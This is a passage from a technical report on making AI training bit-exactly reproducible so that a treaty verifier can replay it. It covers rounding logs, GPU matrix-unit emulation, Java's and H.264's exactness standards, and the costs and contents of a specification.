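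However, native sums would pass the check less often in NVFP4, because its scales can each contribute a whole-number factor of up to 15, which raises the largest product from 144 to 32,400. Even if all the scales had the same exponent, only 517 terms would be certain to fit, compared with 116,508 in MXFP4 with equal scales.

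## Recording the roundings or emulating the other side's chip

Canonical arithmetic slows down the prover's whole run so that a verifier can replay a small part of it. Two other methods aim for an exact match without making every chip add numbers in the same way. The prover can record the roundings that a different chip might not reproduce, or the verifier can emulate the prover's chip in software.

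### Rounding logs

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) considers a client who pays a company to train a model and later asks an auditor to check the work on another type of GPU. The trainer and the auditor both compute in 64-bit floating point and round the results to FP32 after every layer, in both the forward and backward passes. Differences between the GPUs start in the last bits of the 64-bit numbers, and the rounding nearly always removes them.

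The rounding fails to remove a difference when a result lies almost exactly halfway between two FP32 numbers. For example, if the trainer's GPU computes 1.23501 and the auditor's computes 1.23499, rounding to three significant digits gives 1.24 and 1.23, and the two runs then diverge. To prevent this, the trainer logs which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way.

But copying every direction would cause new errors. If the trainer computes 1.24001 and the auditor computes 1.23999, both round to 1.24, but the trainer rounds down and the auditor rounds up. An auditor who copied "down" would get 1.23. The trainer therefore logs a direction only when its result is more than a set threshold away from the nearest FP32 number, and otherwise logs "ignore".

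Srivastava and colleagues chose the thresholds by comparing each layer type's outputs on pairs of GPUs. The thresholds are fractions of the gap between neighbouring FP32 numbers, so 0.5 is the halfway point. The threshold was 0.305 for convolutions and 0.499 for normalization, which varies less between GPUs.

The researchers tested every pairing of three NVIDIA GPUs, the A40, the Titan XP and the RTX 2080 Ti. The tasks were training ResNet-50, an image network with 23 million parameters, from scratch and fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, on Shakespeare. In both tasks, the auditor reproduced the trainer's model exactly, but with rounding and no log, the two runs diverged. The researchers also had to change how GPT-2's dropout drew its random numbers, because GPUs given the same seed produced different numbers when the program drew more than 40,960 at a time.

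### What the logs cost

A log entry has three possible values, so five entries fit in a byte. One training step produced 105 megabytes of log for ResNet-50 and 22 megabytes for GPT-2. For ResNet-50, only about 25 of the roughly 456 million entries per step changed the auditor's result. When the researchers also cleared the last five bits of each FP32 number, no entry changed a result. Coarser rounding makes near-ties rarer but can't rule them out, so a long run would still need the log.

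GPT-2's log took less than a hundredth of the space needed to save the model's parameters at every step. However, this comparison depends on the experiment's small batches, because the log grows with the number of tokens and the parameters do not. Each GPT-2 step processed 512 tokens and produced about 43 kilobytes of log per token. At that rate, a step in the main stage of Open-1B's training would produce about 200 gigabytes of log, compared with 16 gigabytes for a saved state. A larger model would also need more log per token than GPT-2. A prover whose own runs are repeatable could avoid storing these logs by waiting until the verifier chooses a step, then replaying that step to generate its log.

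A training step took the trainer 28 seconds instead of 24 for ResNet-50, and 11 instead of 8 for GPT-2. The auditor took 31 seconds for ResNet-50 and 13.5 for GPT-2. The slowdown for a real laboratory would probably be much larger. Srivastava and colleagues describe their baseline only as training without rounding or disk writes, so it may already use 64-bit arithmetic. A laboratory that normally trains in BF16 or a 4-bit format would be slowed further by the switch to 64 bits. In principle, it could compute in FP32 and round to a 16-bit format instead, but the experiments do not cover that.

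A dishonest trainer could also choose its roundings. If the auditor's results are close to a tie in n places, the trainer can pick any of 2ⁿ models. Srivastava and colleagues consider this freedom too small for the trainer to plant a chosen backdoor. In their tests, switching GPUs moved the final parameters by a distance of 1.1, while changing the order of the data moved them by 133.

The argument depends on the auditor copying the log only when a result is near a tie. The published correction rule does not include a check for this, so a false entry could move any value to the FP32 number on its other side. A treaty version would need such a check, and the parties would have to agree on how close to a tie a result must be. That would bring back a tolerance, though a far smaller one than comparing whole checkpoints requires.

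### Inside the matrix unit

Emulation lets the prover train in any format, but the verifier has to know exactly how the prover's chip rounds. Researchers have had to work this out by testing the chips. Khattak and Mikaitis found that the A100 handles 16-bit inputs as follows:

1. It multiplies eight pairs of numbers exactly.
2. It finds the largest exponent among the eight products and the running sum.
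3. It lines up all nine numbers with that exponent in a window 26 bits wide, with two bits before the binary point and 24 after it, and cuts off anything below the window.
4. It adds the nine numbers as integers.
5. It converts the total to FP32, again cutting off the extra bits.

Adding three products shows how wide the window is. The first two, 1 and −1, cancel but fix the window's position. If the third is 2⁻²⁴, the A100 returns it intact, but it loses 2⁻²⁵. The H100's window is one bit wider, so it keeps 2⁻²⁵.

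The table combines the results of Khattak and Mikaitis for NVIDIA with those of *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*:

| Chip | Input format | Products added at once | Binary places kept | Final rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA V100 | 16-bit IEEE | 4 | 23 | Cuts off |
| NVIDIA A100 | 16-bit IEEE or BF16 | 8 | 24 | Cuts off |
| NVIDIA H100 and B200 | 16-bit IEEE or BF16 | 16 | 25 | Cuts off |
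| AMD MI100 | 16-bit IEEE | 4 | All | To nearest |
| AMD MI100 | BF16 | 2 | All | To nearest |

Some of the behaviour is hard to guess. On the V100, for example, adding two products of 2⁻²³ to 2.25 gives a different result depending on whether the 2.25 came from 1.5 × 1.5 or from 1 × 2.25. The unit does not normalize the result of 1.5 × 1.5 before adding, so it keeps one more bit of the small products.

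Khattak and Mikaitis therefore compared their software models with the real chips on 10 million random inputs, correcting the models and repeating the comparison until every result matched. They could still test only a tiny sample, because a sum of 16 products of 8-bit numbers has about 10⁷⁷ possible inputs. A user found a mismatch for very small BF16 products, from which the researchers found another rule for how the chip aligns such numbers.

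Other published descriptions have needed correction. MMA-Sim, a 2025 simulator, covers the matrix units of NVIDIA and AMD chips. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* reports that its new measurements of AMD's chips agree with the simulator's code but differ in places from the accompanying paper. An earlier study had concluded that the MI100 keeps three extra bits when it lines up products, but the chip lost no bits in the new tests.

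### Hawkeye

In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) used such measurements to write a program that repeats an NVIDIA matrix unit's work on an ordinary processor. Two of the researchers had also worked on rounding logs, and the new paper lists the amount of storage the logs need as a drawback.

Hawkeye finds the order of additions by choosing a group of products that should cancel out. If the chip adds the group first, the result is the same as if its products were all zero. If the chip mixes them with other numbers, small values are lost when added to the large ones, and the result changes. The tests showed that chips of the A100's generation add the running sum and the first eight products, then add the other eight, while chips of the H100's generation add all 16 at once.

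The program matched the chips' results on all 100,000 random products of 16 × 16 matrices, across three generations of NVIDIA GPUs and in 16-bit and 8-bit formats. It covers only matrix products, and Badash and colleagues leave attention and complete models to future work.

Their introduction contains an example that conflicts with these findings. The sum is

65,504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001 − 65,504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001,

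for which they report 0 on an L40S and 0.0020 on an A100. Under the rules they recovered, and under those of Khattak and Mikaitis, both chips should return 0, because 0.001 falls below the window. The H100's extra bit would give about 0.00195, so the second result may come from that generation. A verifier would have to test an emulator against the chip itself rather than build it from published descriptions.

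### Emulating a language model

Cankaya went further and emulated a forward pass of Qwen3-4B, a language model with 36 layers, entirely on a CPU. Besides matrix products, the emulation had to reproduce exponentials, reciprocals and reciprocal square roots, which NVIDIA's GPUs compute in separate function units that rely on built-in tables. The results can be off by up to two units in the last place, but the same input always gives the same output, so Cankaya ran these instructions on every possible input and stored the answers. The table for the exponential takes four gigabytes.

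The emulator also had to copy the software's choices:

- **Order of blocks.** The running sum helps to set the position of the matrix unit's window, so the emulator has to process blocks of products in the same order as the GPU.
- **Fused operations.** In attention, NVIDIA's compiler merges a multiplication and an addition from separate parts of the program into a fused multiply-add.
- **Intermediate formats.** Wherever the GPU stores a result in BF16, the emulator has to round at the same point.
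- **Choice of kernel.** cuBLAS selects a kernel from the shape of the matrices by rules that Cankaya could not work out. Cankaya instead queried the library in advance and built a catalog of its choices.

The emulator reproduced every recorded value in the model's feed-forward blocks on the A100, L40, L40S and H100 when the matrix kernels came from CUTLASS, another NVIDIA library. On the A100, it also reproduced all 71 million recorded values in an attention block at 4,000 tokens, and a full forward pass on short inputs. It failed with cuBLAS on the H100 for one matrix product at a length of 100 tokens, where 37.9% of the values differed. The library had switched to a proprietary kernel that Cankaya had not modelled.

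For this kind of check, the prover has to record the model of chip, the exact parameters, how it divided the work among chips, the software versions and the batch size of each forward pass. Most of these stay fixed while the model runs. The batch size can change, but recording it takes only one number per pass.

### The case for leaving the prover's arithmetic alone

The main advantage of emulation is that the prover can keep its fastest software. The verifier does the extra work, and only for the steps it samples. The parties also do not have to agree on a number format or update a standard whenever a new format appears.

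Cankaya's other argument is that rounding leaves a fingerprint of the hardware and software, which canonical arithmetic would remove. Suppose a prover declares that it processed four requests at a time but secretly processed five. The fifth request may change the order of additions in the other four, in which case an exact replay with a batch of four would not match. Similarly, a match can support a declaration about the type of chip.

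However, the fingerprint is too coarse to identify every setup. In Cankaya's tests, the H100 and H200 gave identical results. Khattak and Mikaitis found no difference between the matrix units of the H100 and the newer B200 for 16-bit inputs. A prover might therefore undermine compute accounting by declaring H100s and using faster B200s, unless the software used different kernels for the two chips or their function units rounded differently.

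Batch size also had no effect on the output when the model read prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, because the software used the same kernels regardless of batch size. A training step processes far more tokens at once, so small changes in how the prover batches them may not affect the results of the forward pass.

The verifier also needs exact emulation, or the same type of chip, to read the finer details. Cankaya replayed A100 results on an H100 and compared the effect of a false declaration with the ordinary difference between the two chips. Declaring the wrong 4-bit format for the parameters caused a difference 26.7 times as large as the ordinary one, which was easy to detect, but declaring the wrong batch size caused one only 1.08 times as large, which was not.

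### Emulating training

Cankaya's results cover inference, but training also involves the backward pass and summing gradients across chips. Atomic additions are a particular problem because the prover cannot reconstruct their order afterwards. They appeared in Cankaya's inference tests only in certain kernels for models with integer parameters, but they are more common in training, for example in the backward pass of attention and in some normalization kernels.

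The prover can switch to deterministic kernels, as DeepSeek did for DeepSeek-V4, but usually loses some speed. The emulator would also have to reproduce the order in which the network combined gradients from thousands of chips. No published emulator appears to have reproduced a complete training step.

Checking training also takes far more computation than checking a model's answer to a question. Hawkeye took 41 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an Apple M4 Pro processor. An A100 running at its peak BF16 rate would need less than half a millisecond, so the emulation is about 120,000 times slower. At Hawkeye's speed, one M4 Pro would need about five months to compute the matrix products involving parameters in a single main-stage step of Open-1B. Checking 300 steps would take 1,000 processors about a month and a half, not counting the attention computation.

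Badash and colleagues did not optimize their program, and they suggest a GPU version could be faster. Cooper and colleagues, who built ReproFuse, see slow replay on CPUs as a reason to make the kernels themselves identical across chips.

Cankaya's estimate for inference is much lower, but it relies on an assumed speed. Checking 3,200 sequences a day from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would take three large server processors if emulation were as fast as ordinary arithmetic. Cankaya expects emulation to need at least ten times as many. At the speed that Badash and colleagues measured, the same work would take about 15,600 M4 Pros. A 192-core server processor would be faster than an M4 Pro, but probably not by enough to match Cankaya's estimate without faster software.

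### Learning a rival's chip and software

A verifier can learn a lot about a library's arithmetic without seeing its source code. Yang and colleagues reconstructed the arithmetic of cuBLAS this way. They wrote a short description of each kernel, recording for example where it splits a long sum, and built their own kernels from these descriptions. The new kernels matched cuBLAS bit for bit on NVIDIA's H100, GB200 and GB300, except where cuBLAS had a bug that they discovered. A treaty could require the prover to declare such descriptions instead of handing over its library.

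But this knowledge goes out of date. Cankaya found that updating CUDA from version 11.8 to 12.1 changed a model's internal values by 1% to 5%, because cuBLAS used different kernels. The verifier would have to repeat some of the work for each new chip and for many software updates. An update it had not yet studied could make an honest prover fail.

All these methods also require access to the chip. Cankaya needed to run every input through the function units, and Khattak and Mikaitis needed the real matrix units to correct their models. The researchers who studied AMD's matrix units left out the newest generation because they had no access to it, although AMD sells it commercially. If a state trained on chips that its own industry makes and does not export, it would have to supply samples or at least let the other side test them.

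If the verifier had such samples, it could replay the training on them directly. But a chip from the prover might contain a hidden circuit that reproduces a false result. With an emulator, the verifier doesn't have to rely on the chip during the replay, but it still has to trust that the samples behaved normally during testing. Random tests would almost certainly miss a circuit that changes its arithmetic only for a few secret inputs.

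A mismatch would also be harder to interpret than under canonical arithmetic, where a published rule determines the correct answer whichever chip is used. The prover could claim that the emulator was incomplete, which would be plausible given the history of these models. To settle the dispute, the parties would have to run the same inputs on the prover's own type of chip, whose behaviour would count as correct by definition.

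## Java and H.264: earlier standards that fixed results to the bit

Competing manufacturers have agreed on exact results before, though for much smaller computations than AI training. The programming language Java required identical floating-point results on every computer when Sun Microsystems released it in 1996. Sun relaxed the rule in 1998, and Java's later developers restored it in 2021. The video standard H.264 has required every decoder to produce identical pictures since 2003.

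### Java's first rule on Intel's x87 unit

Sun promised that a Java program would run the same way anywhere. On each computer, a program called a virtual machine runs the compiled code. Java's original rule required every basic floating-point operation to return a true 32-bit or 64-bit result, rounded once. Sun's own SPARC processors worked this way. But most desktop computers had Intel-type processors whose floating-point unit, the x87, computed in 80-bit registers.

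A virtual machine could set the x87 to round significands to the 53 bits of the 64-bit format, but the exponent still had 15 bits instead of 11. Suppose a program multiplies 10²⁰⁰ by 10²⁰⁰ and then divides by 10²⁰⁰. The largest finite number in the 64-bit format is about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸, so the required answer is infinity. The x87 can hold 10⁴⁰⁰ and returns 10²⁰⁰. To get the required answer, the virtual machine had to store each intermediate result in memory, which narrowed the exponent, and then load it back. The Java Grande Forum, which represented researchers and companies that wanted to use Java for scientific computing, reported in its *Response to "Proposal for Extension of Java Floating Point Semantics"* (1998) that this made programs two to four times slower.

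Storing and reloading still gave some wrong results for subnormal numbers, because the x87 first rounded to 53 bits and the store then rounded again to fewer. In decimal, rounding 1.23496 directly to three digits gives 1.23, but rounding it first to four digits gives 1.235, which then rounds to 1.24. Published remedies could make a program ten times slower. The forum called this slowdown "largely a theoretical concern", because virtual machines generally broke Java's rule and accepted the rare wrong bit. Golliver (1998), an Intel engineer, told a Java study group that he knew of no way to multiply or divide on such hardware that followed the rule.

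By then Golliver had found a faster method. Before a multiplication, the program scales one factor down by 2¹⁵³⁶⁰, the ratio between the top of the x87's range and the top of the 64-bit range. The product then becomes subnormal in the register exactly when it would be subnormal in 64 bits, so the x87 rounds it once, at the correct bit. Scaling back up by the same power of two adds no error. This adds only two multiplications, and the forum expected a total slowdown of two to four times.

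These figures are closer to estimates than measurements. Based on short listings of machine code, the forum gave about 19 processor cycles per pass through the inner loop of a matrix product on a Pentium under the strict rule, and 8 or 9 under a relaxed one. *Recent Progress of the Java Grande Numerics Working Group* (Boisvert, 1999) gives a slowdown of 2 to 10 times without describing a test.

### Kahan and Darcy's objections

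William Kahan, the main designer of IEEE 754, and Joseph Darcy attacked Java's rule in *How Java's Floating-Point Hurts Everyone Everywhere* (1998), presented at a workshop that March. They argued that a language cannot enforce exact reproducibility, using matrix multiplication as their example. On most processors of the time, the obvious program ran at least three times slower than one that ordered its work to suit the chip's memory. A version tuned for Sun's UltraSPARC ran about six times slower on Intel's Pentium Pro than the best version for that chip. Programmers would therefore use differently ordered programs on different machines, and the results would differ even if every operation followed Java's rule.

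Kahan and Darcy also objected that Java's rule denied people better arithmetic they had already paid for. Over 95% of desktop computers had the wider registers, which carry 11 extra significant bits. They tested two programs that calculate how far a loaded steel beam bends. Both programs find an approximate solution, measure how badly it fails to satisfy the equations, and use that error to correct it. The corrections greatly improved the answer on PCs and older Macs, which added up the error in extended precision, but usually helped little on more expensive workstations without the extra bits.

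Kahan and Darcy described "exact reproducibility" as Sun's euphemism for "Do as Sun's SPARCs do". They doubted that Sun could impose a rule that disadvantaged its competitors' chips, and predicted that companies would abandon exactness when it became too slow. They still wanted programmers who needed identical results to be able to ask for them, and everyone else to have predictable access to the chip's full precision.

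### The relaxed rule in Java 1.2

In May 1998, Sun proposed letting virtual machines use the x87's extra precision as well as its wider exponent. The Java Grande Forum objected that this would make programs unpredictable. If a program stored the value of 1/3 and then compared it with a newly computed 1/3, whether the two were equal would depend on which one the virtual machine had kept in a register.

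The forum's counterproposal kept the 53-bit significand but allowed the wider exponent for intermediate results only. Results would then differ between machines only where a calculation went outside the 64-bit format's range. Sun adopted the main idea in Java 1.2, released in December 1998. Programmers who needed the original rule could mark code with a new keyword, strictfp.

Boisvert reports that Sun turned down two other parts of the counterproposal. One would have required each virtual machine to use the wider exponent either for all intermediate results or for none, but this needed new virtual machine instructions. The other would have allowed fused multiply-adds, which Sun wanted to study further. IBM measured what the ban on fusion cost on one of its own workstations, an RS/6000 model 590:

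| Program | Without fusion, million operations a second | With fusion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix product | 100.9 | 209.8 | 2.1 |
| Cholesky factorization (a step in solving equations) | 83.4 | 129.9 | 1.6 |
| Neural-network data mining | 94.5 | 120.5 | 1.3 |

These are the only slowdowns here that come from timed programs. RepOps, the library behind Open-1B, has the same ban.

In a newsgroup post titled *Re: floating point*, Darcy (1998) explained that the relaxed rule would also apply to existing compiled files. A company that relied on the original bit-exact results had to add the keyword and recompile its code.

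Functions such as the sine had never followed a common rule in practice. Java's specification required developers to use the algorithms in fdlibm, Sun's free math library, but Boisvert was unsure whether anyone did, and results differed between platforms. The forum considered two strict rules. The ideal was correct rounding, but nobody had yet written the functions in Java itself. The other was to prescribe one library's code, but this would have made its small errors compulsory, and any later improvement would have changed the results of existing programs.

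### Java 17 and the return to strict results

From about 2001, Intel's processors had a second set of floating-point instructions, SSE2, which works directly on 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. In *JEP 306*, Darcy (2017) proposed making the original rule, which he had earlier criticized, universal again. Intel and AMD had supported SSE2 for so long that a second, looser rule was no longer needed. Darcy says SSE2 handles strict arithmetic "without undue overhead", but gives no measurements. The change took effect in Java 17, released in September 2021.

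Restoring the strict rule was easier than relaxing it had been. A virtual machine had always been free to follow the strict rule everywhere, so any program written correctly for the relaxed rule already had to work under the strict one. Most of the work was deleting text from the specification. Still, the strict rule returned only about twenty years after suitable hardware arrived. It also covers only the basic operations, so programmers who need sines to match exactly on every machine have to call a separate set of functions.

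### Drift in earlier video standards

Video compression depends on exact results because errors carry over from one picture to the next, much as they do between training steps. An encoder predicts each block of a picture, usually from earlier pictures, and sends only the difference. The decoder makes the same prediction and adds the difference. The encoder and decoder must predict from the same earlier pictures, so the encoder also decodes its own output.

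Earlier standards compressed the differences with the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a block of 8 × 8 values as a sum of cosine patterns. Most of these cosines are irrational, so a computer can only approximate them. The standards did not prescribe how to calculate the inverse transform, which turns the patterns back into picture values. According to Tavares, Silva and Navarro's *H.263 Video Codec Performance with a Fast 8x8 Integer IDCT*, an IEEE standard set the accuracy needed to avoid large drift between encoder and decoder. If the encoder computed 10.499 and the decoder 10.501, the encoder would round to 10 and the decoder to 11. Both could comply with the standard, and their pictures could still slowly diverge until the encoder sent a picture that did not depend on earlier ones.

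Old recordings still have this problem. A developer commenting on the blog Lair Of The Multimedia Guru in 2017 pointed out that encoders for the older formats still used many different inverse transforms. A decoder can't reproduce the encoder's pictures exactly without knowing which transform the encoder used.

### H.264's integer transform

H.264 replaces the cosines with small whole numbers. Malvar, Hallapuro and colleagues, in *Low-Complexity Transform and Quantization in H.264/AVC*, explain that computers can calculate its 4 × 4 transform exactly, using only additions and shifts in 16-bit arithmetic. A shift doubles or halves a binary number by moving its digits one place. The encoder's matrix is:

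```
1   1   1   1
2   1  −1  −2
1  −1  −1   1
1  −2   2  −1
```

The encoder applies the matrix to every row of a block and then to every column. Suppose that all four rows contain the differences 10, 12, 9 and 5. Each row gives:

- 10 + 12 + 9 + 5 = 36
- 2 × 10 + 12 − 9 − 2 × 5 = 13
- 10 − 12 − 9 + 5 = −6
- 10 − 2 × 12 + 2 × 9 − 5 = −1

Because the rows are identical, the column step puts four times these numbers in the top row and zeros everywhere else. The top row becomes 144, 52, −24 and −4. The encoder then quantizes this row and, at a fine setting, might send 36, 8, −6 and 0.

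The decoder has to follow the standard exactly:

1. It multiplies the four numbers by 16, 20, 16 and 20, which it takes from a table in the standard. This gives 576, 160, −96 and 0.
2. It adds and subtracts the first and third numbers, which gives 480 and 672.
3. It takes half the second number minus the fourth, and the second number plus half the fourth. This gives 80 and 160.
4. It combines these results: 480 + 160 = 640, 672 + 80 = 752, 672 − 80 = 592 and 480 − 160 = 320.
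5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 on the columns. Here, this only copies the top row into the other three.
6. It adds 32 to each number, divides by 64 and drops the remainder. Every row becomes 10, 12, 9 and 5.

The decoder recovered the original block in this example, but at coarser settings it usually would not. The standard guarantees only that every decoder gets the same block from the same numbers.

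Using whole numbers does not guarantee this by itself. Integer sums are the same in any order, but halving an odd number rounds down, so the order of the steps matters. Half of 1 becomes 0, and half of −1 becomes −1. For example, a block might have only one nonzero number after step 1, a 1 in the second row and second column. Before the final division, the last entry in the second row is −1 if the decoder processes rows first and 0 if it processes columns first. The division by 64 removes most such differences, but not all.

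H.264 therefore requires the rows to be transformed first. In the mailing-list post *Inverse 4x4 transform and the 1-D transform order*, Sullivan (2006), a leader of the standard's development, corrected an engineer who had read it differently. Sullivan suspected that the engineer was using an old draft.

### Conformance bitstreams

An exact rule makes decoders easy to test. The *Draft Text of H.264/AVC Conformance Specification* (Suzuki, 2004) lists more than 150 test files, most of which test particular features of the standard. Each package contains a compressed video (the bitstream), the correct decoded pictures or their hashes, a short description and a readable trace of the bitstream. The tester runs the decoder on the video and compares its output with the correct pictures or hashes. Every brightness and colour value must be identical. Separate tests check that the decoder outputs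 pictures on time.

A finished product may not give an outside tester access to the decoded samples before they reach the display. In that case, Suzuki's draft leaves the test to the manufacturer during development.

Encoders can compress a video in any way that produces a bitstream that follows the standard's rules. Testers check a bitstream by running it through a reference decoder, a program published with the standard. According to Suzuki's draft, a run with no reported errors gives only "a strong presumption" that the bitstream conforms, because the program does not check every requirement.

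ITU-T (2016), the standards body of the United Nations telecommunications agency, likewise says the tests are not exhaustive. It approved the first version in March 2005. A correction six months later added tests for required features that the first version had missed, and the 2012 edition corrected errors in the bitstreams. Other editions added tests for new profiles, which are named sets of features that a decoder's maker can claim it supports. A new profile doesn't change the correct output for older videos, whereas Java 1.2 changed the rule for existing programs.

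### Lessons for a treaty on training

The slowdown depended on how well the rule suited existing chips. Java's rule matched SPARC processors but slowed programs on the x87, while H.264's designers chose a transform that even simple processors could compute quickly. The fixed-order FP32 training method avoids the matrix unit and so resembles Java on the x87, while CertiSum uses the unit and is closer to H.264. H.264's designers had an easier task, though, because they needed a transform that compressed well, whereas a training rule must also produce a competitive model.

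Java's history also suggests that a rule that slows computation at first may not do so later, since SSE2 made Java's strict arithmetic fast. Supporters of such a rule cannot count on this, however, because new chips can also make a type of arithmetic slower, as NVIDIA's B300 did with int8. A treaty that fixed its arithmetic for decades would depend on chipmakers continuing to support that arithmetic.

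The companies that adopted Java and H.264 wanted their products to work together, so neither case shows that exact rules hold between adversaries. A manufacturer whose decoder produced wrong pictures would annoy its own customers and would have little reason to hide a deviation. Public test files and manufacturers' own tests work well under those conditions. But a state that wanted to cheat could build a system that recognized the public tests and gave correct results only for them.

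Even cooperative companies broke Java's rule requiring bit-exact results when following it was too slow. This made the last bit wrong in a few very small numbers, and hardly anyone noticed. Under a treaty, the same shortcut could make a replay fail even though no one had cheated, and the failure could look like evidence of a violation.

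## What a treaty text would have to fix, and what it would cost

Java's rule applied to single operations, and H.264's applies to small blocks of a picture. A rule for AI training would have to make every operation in a training step produce the same bits on whatever chips the parties own. No one has yet demonstrated all of this over a full training run, though parts of it have been demonstrated in several systems.

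### The systems compared

The figures in the table come from each system's developers, except the one for Megatron Core, NVIDIA's training library, which comes from Rhyner and colleagues.

| System and method | Same bits across | Chips tested | Work | Running time and baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iakymchuk and colleagues' matrix product: exact sums | Any order of addition, by design | NVIDIA K20c, AMD HD 7970 | Matrix products | Up to 12 times (NVIDIA) and 16 times (AMD) their own ordinary 64-bit product |
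| Megatron Core's deterministic mode: repeatable kernels | Repeated runs | NVIDIA GPUs | Training | 1.02 times its usual mode |
| RepOps in 2025: one order of additions | Different chips, by design | T4, RTX 3090, A100 | Training and inference | For training, 1.7 to 4.7 times PyTorch in FP32 |
| ReproFuse: one order of additions | Three GPUs, for seven matrix shapes | A100, L40S, H100 | Inference, linear layers only | 2.4 to 5.6 times the matrix unit's TF32 mode |
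| Open-1B: integers and one order of additions | Restarts on the same cluster | H100 | Training | 5.2 to 6.8 times PyTorch in BF16, without hashing |
| CertiSum: exact 4-bit sums | Repeated runs, layouts, AMD and NVIDIA | MI350X, GB200 | Training and inference | 1.12 to 1.6 times its own non-exact version, on the MI350X |
| Rounding logs | Pairs of NVIDIA GPUs | A40, Titan XP, RTX 2080 Ti | Training | For the prover, 1.2 to 1.4 times training without rounding or a log |
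| Hawkeye: emulation | NVIDIA GPUs and an ordinary processor | Three NVIDIA generations | Matrix products | No slowdown for the prover; about 120,000 times an A100's peak-rate time for a verifier with one M4 Pro |

The figures in the last column can't be used to rank the systems because their developers used different baselines. CertiSum's figure is relative to 4-bit training. Compared with BF16, the format of Open-1B's baseline, CertiSum took 0.81 to 1.00 times as long with larger inputs. Open-1B's figure would be worse against a faster format. If a laboratory had ordinary 8-bit training software that ran 1.5 times as fast as PyTorch in BF16, Open-1B would take 7.8 to 10.2 times as long.

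The quality of the baseline software also matters. Donaghy and colleagues compared RepOps with compiled PyTorch and NVIDIA's tuned libraries, while Rhyner and colleagues compared CertiSum with a baseline they wrote themselves. The guarantees differ too. Megatron Core's 2% figure is for a guarantee that doesn't help a verifier using different chips.

With these reservations, the ratios convert into the following times for a run that would otherwise take 100 days:

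| Ratio | Days |
|---|---|
| Open-1B against PyTorch in BF16, without hashing | 520 to 680 |
| Open-1B against PyTorch in BF16, hashing every step | 670 to 720 |
| CertiSum against its non-exact version, larger inputs | 112 to 160 |
| CertiSum against its non-exact version, smaller inputs | 115 to 177 |
| CertiSum against BF16, larger inputs | 81 to 100 |

A prover with spare chips could avoid the delay by using more of them. If training scaled perfectly, finishing in 100 days would take 5.2 to 6.8 times as many chips at Open-1B's ratio without hashing, or 1.12 to 1.6 times as many at CertiSum's. Energy use may rise less than running time. Donaghy and colleagues report that their GPUs drew about half their maximum power on average. Their run was 6.7 times slower than PyTorch on the same machines, so if PyTorch would have drawn full power, the run used about 3.4 times as much energy.

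These figures don't account for model quality. Open-1B might need four to five times as many tokens to make up for its higher loss, based on the crude extrapolation from its training curve. Combined with the slowdown, that would take 21 to 34 times as much chip time as BF16 training.

### Contents of a specification

The parties would have to settle at least the items below. The choice between a fixed order of additions and exact summation changes only some of them.

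| Item | With a fixed order | With exact summation |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | Any format, but floating-point sums must stay off the matrix unit | Short formats with a narrow range, so that exact sums are cheap |
| Conversion to short formats | Scale, rounding, ties and block boundaries | The same |
| Long sums | Order, grouping, segment lengths and use of fused multiply-adds | Final format and rounding |
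| Exponentials and other functions | Correct rounding or a shared table | The same |
| Subnormals | Treatment at every addition | Treatment of inputs and final results |
| Random numbers | Generator, seed and position of each draw | The same |
| Gradient sums across chips | One grouping for every layout, or a record of the prover's layout | Exact partial sums until the last addition, which means more network traffic |
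| Data order | One numbered stream for any number of chips | The same |
| Optimizer | Formats, order of operations, and a grouping for the gradient's length | The same, with the length computed from an exact sum |
| Hash points | When to hash, and the order in which data enters the hash | The same |

Rhyner and colleagues add that every layout must use the same masks (which determine the tokens that attention may use), loss scaling and rounding points. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is also easy to overlook. Open-1B's learning rate follows a cosine curve based on the number of tokens processed. If two math libraries returned cosines that differed in the last bit, every parameter's update could change.

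Hashes also depend on bits that have no effect on ordinary arithmetic. IEEE 754 has a special value, NaN ("not a number"), for results such as 0/0. Lemieux and Overton (2026) point out in *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* that the standard allows many bit patterns for NaN and that chipmakers follow no common practice. Zero can also carry a plus or minus sign. Two chips could therefore agree on every value and still produce different hashes. CertiSum avoids the problem with zero by always returning an exact zero as +0. A common rule would have to specify one bit pattern for NaN and one for zero.

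Hashing can also make the result depend on the layout again. In Open-1B, each GPU hashes its own share of the model, so a machine with a different number of GPUs would produce different hashes from identical parameters. The parties could instead hash fixed blocks of the whole model in a set order.

Stochastic (random) rounding needs an equally precise definition. P3109, an IEEE working group's draft standard for machine-learning arithmetic, has three versions of it. In each, the program supplies the random bits explicitly (Fitzgibbon, Wintersteiger and Sarnoff, 2026, *Novel Aspects of IEEE SA P3109 Arithmetic Formats for Machine Learning*), so two parties can share them, but they also have to choose the same version. Suppose a number lies a fifth of the way from one representable value to the next, and a three-bit random draw gives 6. Versions A and C both multiply 0.2 by 8 to get 1.6, convert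 that to a whole number, add the draw, and round up if the total is at least 8. Version A drops the fraction and gets 1 + 6 = 7, so it rounds down. Version C rounds 1.6 to 2 and gets 2 + 6 = 8, so it rounds up.

### Why exact sums leave chipmakers more freedom

Requiring exact sums fixes the result but lets each chipmaker choose how to compute it. One could use 4-bit matrix units, another could use BF16 units on the same 4-bit numbers, and a third could add integers. Each could redesign its adder without asking the other parties, as long as the sums remained exact.

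A treaty text could specify the method of calculation by fixing the order in which numbers are added. This is manageable outside the matrix unit, where a chip's arithmetic follows IEEE 754, and it may add little time. Yang and colleagues made a compiler add numbers in a balanced tree, pairing neighbouring terms, then neighbouring sums. After they also rearranged the data to suit the tree, 19 of 27 kernels on two NVIDIA GPUs ran within 10% of their speed without a fixed order, and the slowest ran at 57% of that speed.

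To use the matrix unit for floating-point sums, the parties would have to specify a circuit. *Generalized Methodology for Determining Numerical Features of Hardware Floating-Point Matrix Multipliers* (2025) tests for the features that such a specification would need:

- whether the unit keeps subnormal inputs and outputs
- how many products it adds at once
- how many extra bits it keeps for alignment and for carries
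- how it rounds, including when it combines two groups of products

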